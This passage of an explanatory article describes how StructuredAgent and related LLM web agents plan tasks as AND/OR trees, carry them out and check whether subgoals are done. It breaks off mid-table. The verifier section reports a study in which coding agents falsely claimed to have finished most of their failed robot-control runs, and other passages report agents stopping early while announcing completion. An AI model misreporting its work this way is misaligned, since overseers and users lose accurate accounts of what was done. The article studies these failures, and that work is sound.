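# AND/OR tree planning for language-model agents, and how a wrong subgoal becomes a wrong answer

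## What is an AND/OR tree, and why give one to a browser agent?

An AND/OR tree is a way of writing down a plan. The task is at the top, and each goal splits into smaller ones, which are either parts that must all succeed (AND) or alternatives of which one is enough (OR). Artificial intelligence researchers have used these trees for about half a century, mostly for proving theorems and playing games. In 2025 and 2026 they began giving them to language-model agents that work in a web browser. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest published design, a system of the same name. A plan in this form is easy to read and to repair one part at a time. However, a well-formed plan can still rest on something false, and the agent then gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

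### What a browser agent sees

In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program shows the model the current web page, the model writes an action, and the program performs that action in the browser. The loop then repeats with the resulting page. The model that chooses the actions is called the agent's backbone model.

The model usually receives the page as text. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) give their agent the page's accessibility tree, a cut-down version of the HTML that keeps only what matters for reading and using the page. The tree lists each element's role (link, button, text box), visible text, properties and identifying number. To start a route on a map site, the model writes a command to type "Hobart Street, Pittsburgh" into the box labelled "From", and a browser-automation library does the typing. StructuredAgent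 also reads text and HTML, not images of the page, and chooses among operations such as clicking, typing, scrolling, going back and recording a note.

All of this is much less than the full state of the site. The page doesn't show the stock in a shop's database, the pages behind the links, or what the server will do after the next click. Content can also change while the agent is working. Both research groups therefore model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for acting without full information. When the site is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$, the site moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent doesn't know $T$ or $s$ and receives only an observation $o$. Since many states can fit one observation, the agent needs the whole history $o_1, \dots, o_t$ to choose a sensible action at step $t$.

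In practice, the whole history rarely fits. Lobo and colleagues report that a single page can exceed 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) gives a usual range of 20,000 to 80,000. Many agents keep the current page and a summary of the earlier ones. The backbone model relies on what it learned in training for everything else about the site or the world.

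### How success passes up the tree

The intermediate results in a plan are its subgoals, and a decomposition is the set of subgoals into which a goal divides. The leaves of StructuredAgent's tree are action nodes, each of which holds one browser operation or one note. Above them, write $s(n) = 1$ if node $n$ has succeeded and $0$ if it hasn't. For a node with children $c_1, \dots, c_k$ the rule is

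$$\text{AND node: } s(n) = s(c_1) \wedge s(c_2) \wedge \dots \wedge s(c_k)$$

$$\text{OR node: } s(n) = s(c_1) \vee s(c_2) \vee \dots \vee s(c_k)$$

An AND node fails if any of its children fails, whereas an OR node fails only if every alternative fails. This matters on long tasks, because five independent steps that each work 90% of the time all work together only 59% of the time. An OR node with two independent alternatives that each work 60% of the time works 84% of the time. The 84% figure depends heavily on that independence, because two alternatives that share a mistaken assumption will fail together.

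Lobo and colleagues illustrate the structure with the task of finding a coffee filter under $50. The complete tree has two levels, with an AND node at the root and two children, "search for coffee filter" and "apply a price filter". The agent must search before it can filter the results, although the logic above doesn't specify an order.

Either child can branch further. Suppose the shop has a box for a maximum price and also a menu for sorting by price. The price subgoal then becomes an OR node, and the whole plan reads

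$$\text{task} = \text{search} \wedge (\text{set maximum price} \vee \text{sort by price})$$

If the price box is broken, that alternative fails, but the agent sorts the results instead and the root still succeeds. But if the search fails, sorting can't complete the task, so the agent may as well drop the price subgoal until it finds another way to search.

In this example, though, both children can succeed before the task is done. When they have, the browser shows a page of coffee filters under $50, but the agent hasn't chosen one or written down its name. The AND rule alone would still mark the root as succeeded. This is a toy example, and StructuredAgent adds a separate check before it accepts a task as finished. But in any tree, the AND rule marks a parent correctly only if its children together accomplish the parent's goal, and the rule can't check whether they do.

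### From the General Problem Solver to the open web

In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that worked by subgoals. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. The program used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation couldn't be used yet, making it usable became a new subgoal, and the program repeated the procedure on that subgoal. The textbook chapter *10.3 An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* traces how this grew into a theory of human thought in Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. *From Human Problem-Solving to Hierarchical Planning-Based Web Agents* (2026), an essay that presents StructuredAgent to general readers, starts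 from that book.

Problem reduction expressed the same idea in logic. A programmer writes rules such as "P if Q and R" and "P if S", meaning that solving both Q and R solves P, and so does solving S alone. These rules form an AND/OR tree when drawn out. Games also fit this structure, because a player needs one good move (OR) that works against every reply (AND). In theorem proving and board games, the solver can see the full state of the problem.

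An AND/OR tree lays out the possible solutions but doesn't specify where to look first. The search algorithm AO* decides that. *The AO\* Algorithm*, a University of Texas page, traces it to papers by Martelli and Montanari in 1973 and 1978 and to a 1980 book by Nilsson, who named it. AO* keeps a graph of every node it has generated, each with an estimate of the cost of solving it. It works on the partial solution with the lowest estimated cost and passes revised costs upward. Ignoring the cost of the branching step itself, an AND node's cost is the sum of its children's costs, and an OR node's cost is that of its lowest-cost child. To guarantee the lowest-cost solution, the estimates must be admissible, meaning they never exceed the true cost.

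Hierarchical task networks get their guidance from people instead. An expert writes a library of decompositions in advance (for example, to travel by train, buy a ticket, go to the station, and board), and the planner uses them to break large tasks down until every remaining step can be executed directly.

Lobo and colleagues argue that the open web supplies none of what these methods need. Nobody can put a reliable lower limit on the number of clicks between an agent and a product it hasn't found yet, so there is no admissible estimate. Classical planners also need a full domain model, a formal list of every action with its preconditions and effects. Websites don't publish one, and a redesign would make it out of date if they did. Shahnovsky and Dror similarly point out that classical planning assumes all possible states are known beforehand and fully observable. Browser tasks are also too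 varied for anyone to have written ready-made decompositions for them all. Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many trial runs before each move, avoids some of these requirements, but Lobo and colleagues rule it out because several runs for every action would take far too much computation.

This argument is right about guarantees but a little too strong otherwise. A language model can guess how promising a page or a strategy looks. Several agents search by such guesses, and StructuredAgent uses them to rank the alternatives under an OR node. The guesses are often useful, but nothing ensures that they err on the safe side. The model can also write decompositions during the task, which the author of a task network would have written in advance. This is probably the main reason AND/OR trees have become practical on the web. In StructuredAgent, ordinary program code maintains the tree, and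 the model makes only local decisions, such as how to split a node. The drawback is that no one reviews the model's decompositions before the agent starts to act on them, whereas a task network's recipe for travelling by train was thought through by someone who knew trains.

### What goes wrong without a tree

A flat agent picks one action at a time, without an explicit hierarchical plan. Shahnovsky and Dror describe its search horizon as a single step. It weighs the actions available on the current page, takes one, and looks again. Over many steps, the agent can lose track of the original goal as more recent instructions accumulate, which they and others call context drift.

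The StructuredAgent essay gives the example of someone who wants three ergonomic office chairs under $400, each from a different brand, with particular lumbar support and adjustable armrests. According to the essay, a typical web agent will find one or perhaps two chairs, then either announce that it has finished or give up.

Part of the trouble is that the agent loses track of what it has already found, and researchers disagree about why. Lobo and colleagues blame short memory. The agent works from the current page and a compressed history, so it effectively forgets a promising chair it saw five pages earlier. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* argues nearly the opposite, that agents take in too much at every step (the raw page, a screenshot, and the full interaction history), most of it irrelevant to the next action. A tree could plausibly help in either case, since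 a list of subgoals marked done or not done is short and can be kept separate from the page text.

Agents also stop too soon. *GTA* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks often spread the needed facts over several sites, analyzes 100 failed tasks. In 90 of them, the agent didn't reach all the pages it needed. Some agents answered after finding only part of the evidence, most often in tasks that involved adding up or comparing numbers, where one figure can look like enough. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, the agent sometimes continued without necessary information when it should have asked the user.

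Agents can also get stuck in dead ends, and Lobo and colleagues print one such failure step by step. The task was to find three trends in women's festive wear on Pinterest, with footwear and a purse to match each in colour, and the instructions explicitly told the agent not to end the search early. AgentOccam, an earlier agent that isn't strictly flat but leaves its backbone model to manage the plan, entered the same search for light pink sandals four times within five steps. It completed two trends, ran one search for the third, and stopped at step 25, reporting that it had failed. StructuredAgent, with the same backbone model, returned all three in 18 steps. This is a single case, and StructuredAgent's designers chose it.

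Stronger models fail in less familiar ways. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long tasks on live websites, with at most 100 steps for each. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement on 44.5% of all tasks and 11% of the hard ones. In half of its 12 runs that scored zero, it gathered information until it ran out of steps and left the document it was supposed to produce empty. GPT-5.4 had seven runs that scored zero, and in four of them it wrote a long plan that named the right pages to visit, then quit after a few steps or none. On tasks with ten to thirty parallel parts, such as planning a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium, both models often got stuck in the opening phase. Both now have newer successors, but the GPT-5.4 runs show that a good plan doesn't help if nothing makes the agent carry it out. StructuredAgent's program code goes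 through the subgoals one after another, so it doesn't rely on the model to continue to the next one.

### The wrong subgoal, carried out well

In all of these failures, the agent forgets a subgoal, abandons it or can't find a way to reach it. An agent can also fail by completing a subgoal that was wrong to begin with. Suppose the coffee filter is for a machine that takes cone-shaped filters, but the backbone model writes "search for basket filters" into the plan without checking. The agent finds basket filters, applies the price limit and records a real product at its real price. Every node in the tree succeeds, even though the filter doesn't fit the machine.

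The error is in a premise, a factual belief that the subgoal takes for granted, which here is the shape of filter that the machine accepts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents break down on long tasks, describes a similar error, "correct actions applied to incorrect targets", in robots and other embodied agents that grasp only part of an instruction. The OR node in the coffee-filter plan doesn't catch the error because setting a maximum price and sorting by price both work on basket filters. Since neither alternative fails, the agent has no reason to go back and check its original search.

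## How does the planner build and carry out its tree?

A mistake like the basket filters enters the plan when the backbone model writes a node's children. In StructuredAgent, the model has few other chances to shape the plan. Program code maintains the tree, picks the next node, sends actions to the browser and records what has succeeded. It calls the model for judgments about a goal or a page, checks the reply's format, and acts on the reply.

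### What the code does and what the model does

Lobo and colleagues designed the system this way in response to agents like AgentOccam. In their view, leaving the whole tree to the model often leads to simplistic plans and poor recovery from errors. According to *From Human Problem-Solving to Hierarchical Planning-Based Web Agents*, language models are good at reading raw HTML, proposing subgoals and judging whether the agent has reached one, but they can't reliably manage a plan of dozens of steps. An earlier version of the design, described in *Hierarchical Planning Agent for Web-Browsing Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025), already combined the AND/OR tree with a memory for candidate products.

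The planner calls the backbone model through five operators. Each operator is a prompt with blanks that the code fills in before sending it to the model.

| Operator | When the code calls it | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Node expansion | On first reaching a node | The node's type, plus its children or its action |
| Observation summarizer | After an action that can change the page | Summaries of the page, the progress and the notes, plus advice on what to do next |
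| Global tree update | At the same point | Nodes to remove and descriptions to reword |
| Node completion check | When the children of an AND node (in practice, the root) have finished | Complete or incomplete, with a reason |
| Node repair | When an AND or OR node has failed | New children, or a recommendation to prune the node |

The last two matter when a branch ends or breaks. The other three run throughout, even on a task where nothing goes wrong.

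### Expanding a node

A new node holds little more than a one-line description. The planner doesn't assign the node a type until it reaches it, and by then the browser is often showing a page that the agent hadn't seen when the model wrote the description. For example, when the browser is on a recipe site's home page, the model can plan to "select a recipe", but it can't name any recipes until the search results appear.

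Lobo and colleagues print the expansion prompt in full. The code fills it with

- the user's task and any constraints on the items, such as a price limit
- the HTML of the current page
- the node's number and description
- summaries of the progress and the notes so far
- information about the node's siblings and its parent's siblings.

The model has some idea of what the neighbouring subgoals cover, but it isn't shown the rest of the tree, so it can't tell how a distant branch is progressing.

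The model first decides the node's type and justifies the choice. A node is an action node ("atomic" in the prompt) if a single browser operation would achieve its goal, or if the information is already on the page and the agent only needs to write it down. For an action node, the model compares the three best candidate actions and picks one. It then writes the exact command, including the identifying number of any link or text box that the command uses.

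If the goal needs several operations, the model chooses between AND and OR. For an AND node, it lists the necessary subgoals in the order the agent should do them. For an OR node, it lists alternative strategies, which the prompt recommends "in cases where failure is probable". If the model is confident about a strategy, it may therefore leave that part of the plan without a fallback.

Each alternative under an OR node gets a score between 0 and 1 for its likelihood of success. In an example in the prompt, the goal is to filter recipes by rating and number of reviews, and the first alternative, scanning the list of results, scores 0.9. The code uses the scores only to order the alternatives.

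The most likely alternative isn't always the best one to try first. Suppose two alternatives succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and take $c_1$ and $c_2$ steps. If the agent tries the first and moves on to the second only when the first fails, the expected number of steps is

$$c_1 + (1 - p_1)\,c_2$$

Trying the first alternative before the second takes fewer steps on average when $p_1/c_1 > p_2/c_2$, where $p$ is an alternative's chance of success and $c$ is the number of steps it takes. Suppose a 12-step strategy works 60% of the time and a 3-step strategy works 50% of the time. Starting with the long one takes 13.2 steps on average, and starting with the short one takes 9. Ranking by likelihood of success alone would pick the slower order. The model may take effort into account when it gives the scores, since the same prompt also calls for speed, but nothing requires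 it to.

The first of the prompt's "very important rules" is that the model should expand nodes in a way that is highly likely to finish the task faster, without very risky actions. The model should not add "speculative or redundant subgoals" or repeat subgoals that the plan already covers. Its highest priority is to satisfy the node's objective, and it must not change that objective or assume a different one.

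There are good reasons for all of these rules. Every extra subgoal requires several model calls and perhaps a page load, and if the model could redefine a subgoal at will, the parent's plan would stop making sense. But the rules are unhelpful when a subgoal rests on a doubtful fact. If the model believes it knows which coffee filters the machine takes, a step to look this up seems redundant. And once "search for basket filters" is in the tree, the model's job at that node is to work out how to do that search. It can still read the user's task and might notice a conflict, but in its reply it can only label the node as AND, OR or atomic, with no option to reject it.

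The prompt's examples don't always follow its definitions of AND and OR. In one, the node "Filter results by rating and number of reviews" is an AND node with five children: click a recipe with 69 ratings, go back, check page 2 if the first recipe doesn't meet the criteria, go back again, and check page 3 if needed. The checks of pages 2 and 3 are fallbacks, so by those definitions they belong under an OR node. Under an AND node, the agent has to do them even if the first recipe meets the criteria, unless a later update removes them.

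### Working through the tree

The code goes through the tree depth-first, finishing one subgoal, including its browser actions, before starting the next. AO\* can instead switch to another part of its graph whenever the estimated cost there becomes lower. Switching is fast when the graph is in memory, but a browser agent has to navigate to another page each time, so depth-first order is probably the better fit.

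The code keeps its pending work on a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry. Each entry pairs a node with one of three execution states. "Entering" means the node still has work to do. "Exiting" means its action or children have run, so the code should now judge the result. "Failed" means the node needs another alternative, a repair or removal. StructuredAgent needs these states because its tree changes during the task and the same node can go through the stack several times, whereas a standard depth-first search works on a fixed graph and only needs to track which nodes it has visited.

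In simplified form, the procedure is

```
push (root, ENTERING)
while the stack is not empty and budget remains:
    pop (node, state)
    if node is DELETED: continue
    if node is PRUNED: pass the failure to its parent; continue

    if state = ENTERING:
        if the parent is an OR node: return the browser to the parent's URL
        if the node has no type yet: EXPAND(node)
        push (node, EXITING)
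        if ACTION: run it
                   if it was not a note: SUMMARIZE; UPDATE_TREE
        if AND:    push the unfinished children as ENTERING, last child first
        if OR:     push only the best unfinished child as ENTERING

    if state = EXITING:
        if the node succeeded: status = SUCCESS
        else: push (node, FAILED)

    if state = FAILED:
        try another alternative, repair the node,
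        or prune it and pass the failure to its parent
```

The code pushes the children of an AND node onto a stack in reverse order. The last entry pushed comes off first, so the agent carries out the children in the intended order. The parent stays below them on the stack in the exiting state, and the code returns to it once all the children have finished.

Under an OR node, the code pushes only the highest-scoring alternative. The others stay in the tree, but the agent acts on them only if the first one fails. The agent therefore accepts the first alternative that works, without trying the others to see whether one is better.

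Before working on any child of an OR node, the code sends the browser back to the URL stored with that node, so each alternative starts from the same page. This doesn't undo every change. For example, if a failed alternative put a product in the shopping cart, the product stays there. The children of an AND node get no such reset, because each one is supposed to continue from the page that the previous one reached. The plans therefore contain many explicit "go back" actions, which the expansion prompt recommends.

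The execution state belongs to an entry on the stack and disappears when the code takes that entry off. Each node also has a lasting status, with six possible values:

- unvisited, when the code hasn't yet processed the node
- visited, when it has, but the outcome is still open
- success, when the node has reached its objective
- fail, when an attempt has failed, although a repair may still save the node
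- pruned, when the node has become irrelevant or impossible
- deleted, when an earlier sibling under an ordered AND node has failed or gone, so that this one no longer applies.

Success, pruned and deleted are closed statuses, and the code doesn't put a node with one of them back on the stack as new work. The difference between pruned and deleted is useful to anyone reading the tree afterwards, because a pruned node was itself rejected, while a deleted node may have been sensible but was cancelled before it could run.

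### What happens after each action

After a click, a search or any other action that can change the page, the code makes two more calls to the model. The first is to the observation summarizer, which reads the new page alongside the agent's records of the task so far and rewrites the summaries of progress and of the notes. The records also include lists of past actions and observations, and the constraints from the user's task.

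Lobo and colleagues prompt the summarizer not to infer details or make assumptions, and not to leave out anything that might influence a later decision. The second instruction is hard to follow completely. For example, the shape of each filter on a page of coffee filters may look unimportant until another page shows which shape the machine needs. If the summary left out the shapes, the agent has to find the first page again.

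The second call is the global tree update. The model receives the task, the new page, the two summaries and a description of the entire tree, and replies with two kinds of command. A "prune" command removes a node that is now irrelevant or a duplicate. An "update" command makes a small revision to the details of a node's description but keeps its intention. For example, a general instruction to look for a cake recipe might become "type eggless cake in search bar".

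With this operator, the model can't create nodes, change their types or reorder them. It also can't touch a node that has already succeeded, and it mustn't prune a child that its parent needs. Lobo and colleagues describe the pruning as otherwise aggressive, to keep the tree small.

So the update can shorten a plan but can't add a missing step. Suppose the search results show that the site now requires a login. If a later node is still unexpanded, the model may be able to add the login when it expands that node. Otherwise, a repair can add the step only after the plan fails. A discovery that undermines finished work is harder to handle. If the agent has already completed "search for basket filters" and then reads that the machine takes cone filters, the update can reword or remove the remaining subgoals, but it can't reopen the search.

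The division of labour is also less clean than *From Human Problem-Solving to Hierarchical Planning-Based Web Agents* suggests. The paper presents it as an advantage that no single model call needs to reason about the entire plan. This is true of expansion, but the global update requires the model to read the whole tree and a full web page after nearly every action, which gets harder as the tree grows. The division does guarantee that a mistaken reply during the update can't rearrange the plan, although it can still remove a branch the agent needed.

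Tasks that involve finding several suitable items can also use a structured memory, a table with a row for each candidate and columns for the user's constraints. Lobo and colleagues illustrate it with a search for a projector and screen. Projector A costs $420 and meets the technical requirements but has no screen, so its row is marked "To Explore", with a note to look for a compatible screen under $30. A bundle at $460 is over budget and projector C lacks the required resolution, so both are marked as deleted. Projector A with an 80-inch screen comes to $445 and becomes a candidate. When the model expands or repairs a node, the code shows it the candidates that satisfy the most constraints.

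### A brownie recipe, step by step

Lobo and colleagues work through the example of finding a vegan chocolate brownie recipe rated at least 4 on allrecipes.com. The table below follows the pseudocode one stack entry at a time. E stands for entering and X for exiting, and the top of the stack is on the left. The stack starts with only the root, 1 E.

| Step | Entry taken | What happens | Stack afterwards |
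|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 E | The model labels the task AND and writes three children: search (1.1), select a recipe (1.2), note the recipe (1.3) | 1.1 E, 1.2 E, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 2 | 1.1 E | The model labels it an action, and the agent types the search query | 1.1 X, 1.2 E, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 3 | 1.1 X | The code confirms success | 1.2 E, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 4 | 1.2 E | The model labels it OR, with recipe A (1.2.1, score 1.0) and recipe B (1.2.2, score 0.95) | 1.2.1 E, 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X |
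| 5 | 1.2.1 E | The agent clicks recipe A | 1.2.1 X, 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 6 | 1.2.1 X | The code confirms success | 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 7 | 1.2 X | One alternative has succeeded, so the OR node succeeds | 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 8 | 1.3 E | The agent writes the recipe into its notes | 1.3 X, 1 X |
| 9 | 1.3 X | The code confirms success | 1 X |
| 10 | 1 X | All three children have succeeded and the completion check passes | empty |

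Recipe B never appears on the stack, and the agent never opens it. Recipe A's score of 1.0 is outside the range the prompt allows, which excludes 0 and 1. This makes no difference here, because recipe A would come first with any score above 0.95.

If the click on recipe A had failed, the code would have returned to the search results and tried recipe B. But suppose the click works and the page shows that the recipe contains butter. Node 1.2.1 is an action node, so it succeeds when the click does. That is enough for its parent, the OR node, so the code moves on to the note without trying recipe B. The model could see the search results when it chose the two recipes, and it may well have chosen sensibly, but the OR node only protects the agent from a recipe that won't open. An unsuitable recipe stays in the plan at least until the check at the root.

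The written trace and the pseudocode differ in two small ways. The trace runs the summarizer and the tree update after all three actions, but the pseudocode skips both after a note, since writing a note doesn't change the page. The trace also confirms the OR node with a completion check, which calls the model, while the pseudocode tests that node in code. The agent ends up with the same recipe either way, but these three actions take at least ten model calls in the pseudocode (five expansions, two summaries, two tree updates and a completion check) and thirteen in the trace.

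In one more call, the model then receives the task, the notes and the tree, and writes an answer using only what they contain. If the notes are incomplete, it still has to give the best answer it can. A fact that the agent saw but never wrote down may therefore not reach the user. The model also no longer has the web pages when it writes the answer, so it can't compare a note with its source.

### A tree from a real run

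Real trees are less tidy than the brownie example. Lobo and colleagues print one for the Pinterest task about festive wear, apparently from a different run than the 18-step success. The three trends were in pink, pista (pistachio) green and powder peach, and each needed a matching purse. In one subgoal, the agent was to look for purses in all three colours, with two possible search terms for each. Written as logic, with "bag" and "clutch" standing for the two searches, the correct plan would be

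$$(\text{pink bag} \vee \text{pink clutch}) \wedge (\text{green bag} \vee \text{green clutch}) \wedge (\text{peach bag} \vee \text{peach clutch})$$

The model labelled the whole subgoal OR instead. The subgoal's description includes the words "trying alternative search terms", which may have led it to choose OR, but only the search terms were alternatives, not the colours. The agent searched for peach purses and found some. Since one child had succeeded, the code marked the entire three-colour subgoal as a success.

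The agent searches separately for purses in the other two colours, green and pink, later in the same tree. The printed tree doesn't show whether the model planned those searches from the beginning or added them after a repair. Without them, only the completion check at the root could have caught the missing colours.

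## How does the planner decide that a subgoal is done or has failed?

StructuredAgent has a different test for each type of node. Most of these tests are short rules in the program code, and only a few use the backbone model's judgement. An OR node counts as done once one of its children succeeds, so StructuredAgent counted a search for purses in three colours as done after finding peach ones.

### The test for each type of node

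An action node succeeds if the browser operation runs. If the browser returns an error, for example because the button is no longer on the page, the code tries again up to a fixed number of times. The code doesn't check the operation's result, so a click on a dead link counts as a success as long as the browser loads something, even a "page not found" message.

*From Human Problem-Solving to Hierarchical Planning-Based Web Agents* lists three situations that would make a person try something else: a filter that returns no results, a page that loads incorrectly, and a product that is out of stock. A click can still run in all three, so the action node can succeed. The agent may still adapt, because the model receives the observation summarizer's summary of the new page at the next expansion. But the tree records no failure, so nothing in the code triggers a repair.

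An OR node succeeds if at least one of its children has succeeded. The code decides this without calling the model.

The full test for an AND node has two parts. Let $V(n)$ be the valid children of node $n$, meaning those that the code hasn't marked as pruned or deleted. Let $m(n) = 1$ if the backbone model confirms that the node has reached its objective, and $0$ if it doesn't. Then

$$s(n) = m(n) \wedge \bigwedge_{c \in V(n)} s(c)$$

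The model's verdict $m(n)$ comes from the node completion check. This check is meant to catch cases that the simple AND rule misses, where all the children succeed but the parent's goal is not accomplished.

In practice, the code runs this check only at the root. Lobo and colleagues found it too strict lower down, where it caused unnecessary retries and failures. This is plausible because wrong rejections add up. Suppose the model rejects 10% of the nodes that have reached their objective. In one set of runs on hard shopping tasks, StructuredAgent's trees had about six AND nodes each. The chance of at least one wrong rejection among six would be $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%, and each one makes the agent repair something that worked. The drawback of dropping the check is that an AND node below the root passes as soon as its children do, even if their combined results don't meet its objective.

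The root doesn't always get the check either. Every repair adds one to a node's revision count, and once the root's count reaches its limit, the code accepts the root as soon as its children have succeeded, without asking the model. The limit prevents the agent from repairing a plan forever, but it also means the plans that needed the most repairs can finish without a final check.

The model's completion check can also turn a failed AND node into a success. The pseudocode runs this check on a failed node if it has no children left to try and at least one child succeeded. Suppose the agent can't get the price filter to work, but all the coffee filters in the results cost less than $50. The model can then judge the node complete, and the code marks it as a success.

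The published rules are inconsistent about pruned children. The description of the algorithm leaves them out of the test, as in the formula above, but the accompanying table of statuses has an AND node fail if any child is pruned. The code uses "pruned" both for a redundant step that the tree update removed and for a necessary step that failed. If pruned children don't count, an AND node below the root can succeed without a step it needed. If they do count, removing a redundant step makes the parent fail unless the model's verdict overrides the result. In the tree from the Pinterest run, the search for peach purses is an AND node with the status "success", even though the numbering of its children skips 3 and 7, presumably because the agent removed those two. This suggests that pruned children don't count, but a verdict from the model could also explain the status.

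### What the completion check reads

For the completion check, the code gives the backbone model

- the user's task and its explicit constraints
- the description of the node
- the description and status of each child
- the progress summary and the notes summary
- the summarizer's latest advice on what to do next.

The published prompts for expansion, repair and the tree update all have a slot for the HTML of the current page, but the prompt for the completion check doesn't. The model therefore judges whether the task is complete from statuses set by the code and text it wrote in earlier calls.

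Lobo and colleagues instruct the model to look for subgoals that are missing, unfinished or in the wrong order. At the root, the model must also check every item the agent intends to recommend against every explicit constraint. These instructions are sensible, but the prompt's example of a pass sets a low standard. The task in the example is to find a compact digital camera, and the reason given for the pass is that all the required subgoals are present, in logical order and successful, with no facts about the camera. Since the success of an action means only that the operation ran, this kind of reason adds little to the information the code already had.

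Much of the checking happens earlier, in the observation summarizer, which does read the page. In its progress summary, the model has to list what the agent has done, assess each explicit constraint, and explain why the task isn't finished. In the prompt's example, the agent has found a renewed iPhone 12 Pro for $314.39 in search results. The summary confirms the model, storage, colour and condition, but notes that the agent hasn't opened the product page, where the details may differ, or put the phone in the cart.

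The completion check may come many pages later, and any mistake in these summaries carries over into it. If the summary gives the wrong colour for the phone, the model has nothing to check it against.

Structured Memory, the optional table of candidate products, has stricter rules for what the model records. After reading a page, the model can add, update or delete a row. It must copy exact values from the page and leave out any field the page doesn't show. It can add a product that meets at least 60% of the constraints, marking the row as uncertain and listing what is missing. In a further call, the model reviews the table and corrects these labels. In the projector and screen example, accepting partial matches keeps projector A, which comes without a screen, in the table until the agent finds one.

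The same example also contains a mistake. The table shows a $460 bundle of projector and screen rejected as over budget, but the accompanying task allows up to $500. This is probably a slip in the illustration, since the figures fit the $450 limit in one of the shopping tasks that Lobo and colleagues used. But an agent with this table would have discarded a bundle that met every requirement. The model isn't allowed to update a deleted row, and the completion check wouldn't reveal the mistake because the table isn't among its inputs.

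The table can also be too strict because the model builds its columns from both the explicit and implicit requirements of the task, while the completion check covers only the explicit ones. Lobo and colleagues attribute worse results on easy tasks to overly strict constraints in the table.

### How reliable is a model's verdict?

Models often judge failed work to be successful. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic judges with human labels on 140 attempts at web tasks. The table shows how often each judge was wrong about whether the user's goal was achieved.

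| Judge | Model | Failed attempts it passed | Successful attempts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

A stronger model made the two older judges stricter, so they passed fewer failures but also rejected more successes. Lobo and colleagues ran into the same trade-off when their check was too strict. Even the best of the judges rejected almost a third of the successful attempts, and a check that strict at every AND node would cause constant repairs. The judges assess whole tasks, though, so their error rates don't carry over directly to subgoals.

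Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier does better partly because it uses more evidence. It scores each criterion first from the record of the agent's actions and then again with the relevant screenshots. A difference between the two scores points to a claim that the pages don't support. In one attempt at buying a face wash, the screenshots showed that the agent had miscopied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". StructuredAgent's completion check has only the equivalent of the first score, so an error like "Caron" in the notes would go uncorrected.

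*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate system from StructuredAgent despite the similar name, keeps a subgoal pending until a verifier finds evidence that it is complete, such as a file on disk, a URL or a setting inside an application. In one task, the agent seemed to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file. The subgoal stayed open, and the agent extracted the image another way. The verifier can also revoke a completed subgoal when later evidence contradicts it, whereas success in StructuredAgent is final.

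Wu and colleagues compared this verifier with one given only screenshots, on 354 attempts at desktop tasks. It recognized 81% of the true completions, compared with 67% for the screenshot-only verifier, and the two were about equally likely to be right when they passed an attempt. But when the researchers reviewed 83 failed attempts, they traced 30% mainly to the verifier. It also has less evidence to use in a browser, where the evidence is often visible only on the page and there is no file to check.

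Showing StructuredAgent's model the page during the completion check would probably help, but evidence alone isn't enough. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed to have finished in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%, although they had often received images that showed the failure. A fresh judge that saw only the final images caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same model in a new context, so part of the problem seems to be that an agent in the middle of a task is a poor judge of its own work.

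StructuredAgent checks completion in a separate call with a prompt written for judging, so the check has a fresh context, but it lacks the evidence. Lobo and colleagues do use such evidence when they score the agent in their experiments. A model first copies exact quotations from every page the agent saw, and the judge counts a constraint as met only if the agent's observations, notes or actions support it. They also warn the judge that a search for "size 6" doesn't prove that the results are size 6. Running this during a task would take a lot of time and computation, which may be why the agent has nothing like it.

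### How a failure moves up the tree

The code prunes a node when an action still fails after its retries. A node can also fail before the agent acts, if the model repeatedly fails to produce a usable expansion. The next step depends on the node's parent.

Under an OR node, the code moves on to the next-best alternative. If none are left, it calls the repair operator, and the model can propose new ones.

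When a child of an AND node fails, the code deletes the later siblings, since they usually depend on the failed step, and then tries to repair the parent. The code treats all AND nodes as ordered by default, so it deletes later siblings even when they are independent. If the search for purses had been a correct AND node with one child per colour, a failed search for pink ones would have cancelled the searches for green and peach.

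For a repair, the model receives the current page, the node and its children, the summaries, and the reason for the failure if there is one. It can prune unfinished children and add new ones, which must be small, concrete, and justified by the current page. It must not add anything the agent has already tried, which helps to prevent loops like AgentOccam's four identical searches for sandals. This works well when a button has moved, but less well when the missing information is on another site, because the current page may not point there.

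If the repair produces nothing, or the node has reached its revision limit, the code prunes the node and everything below it. The failure then passes to the next level up, where the same rules apply. If it reaches the root and the root can't be repaired, the whole plan fails.

In the brownie recipe example, suppose the agent has searched the site, but a pop-up covers the results and blocks every click on a recipe. As before, node 1.2 is an OR node with recipes A and B as its alternatives, and node 1.3 is the note. E stands for entering, X for exiting and F for failed. The stack starts as 1.2.1 E, 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X.

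| Entries taken | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 E, X, F | The click on recipe A fails on every try, and the code prunes the node | 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X |
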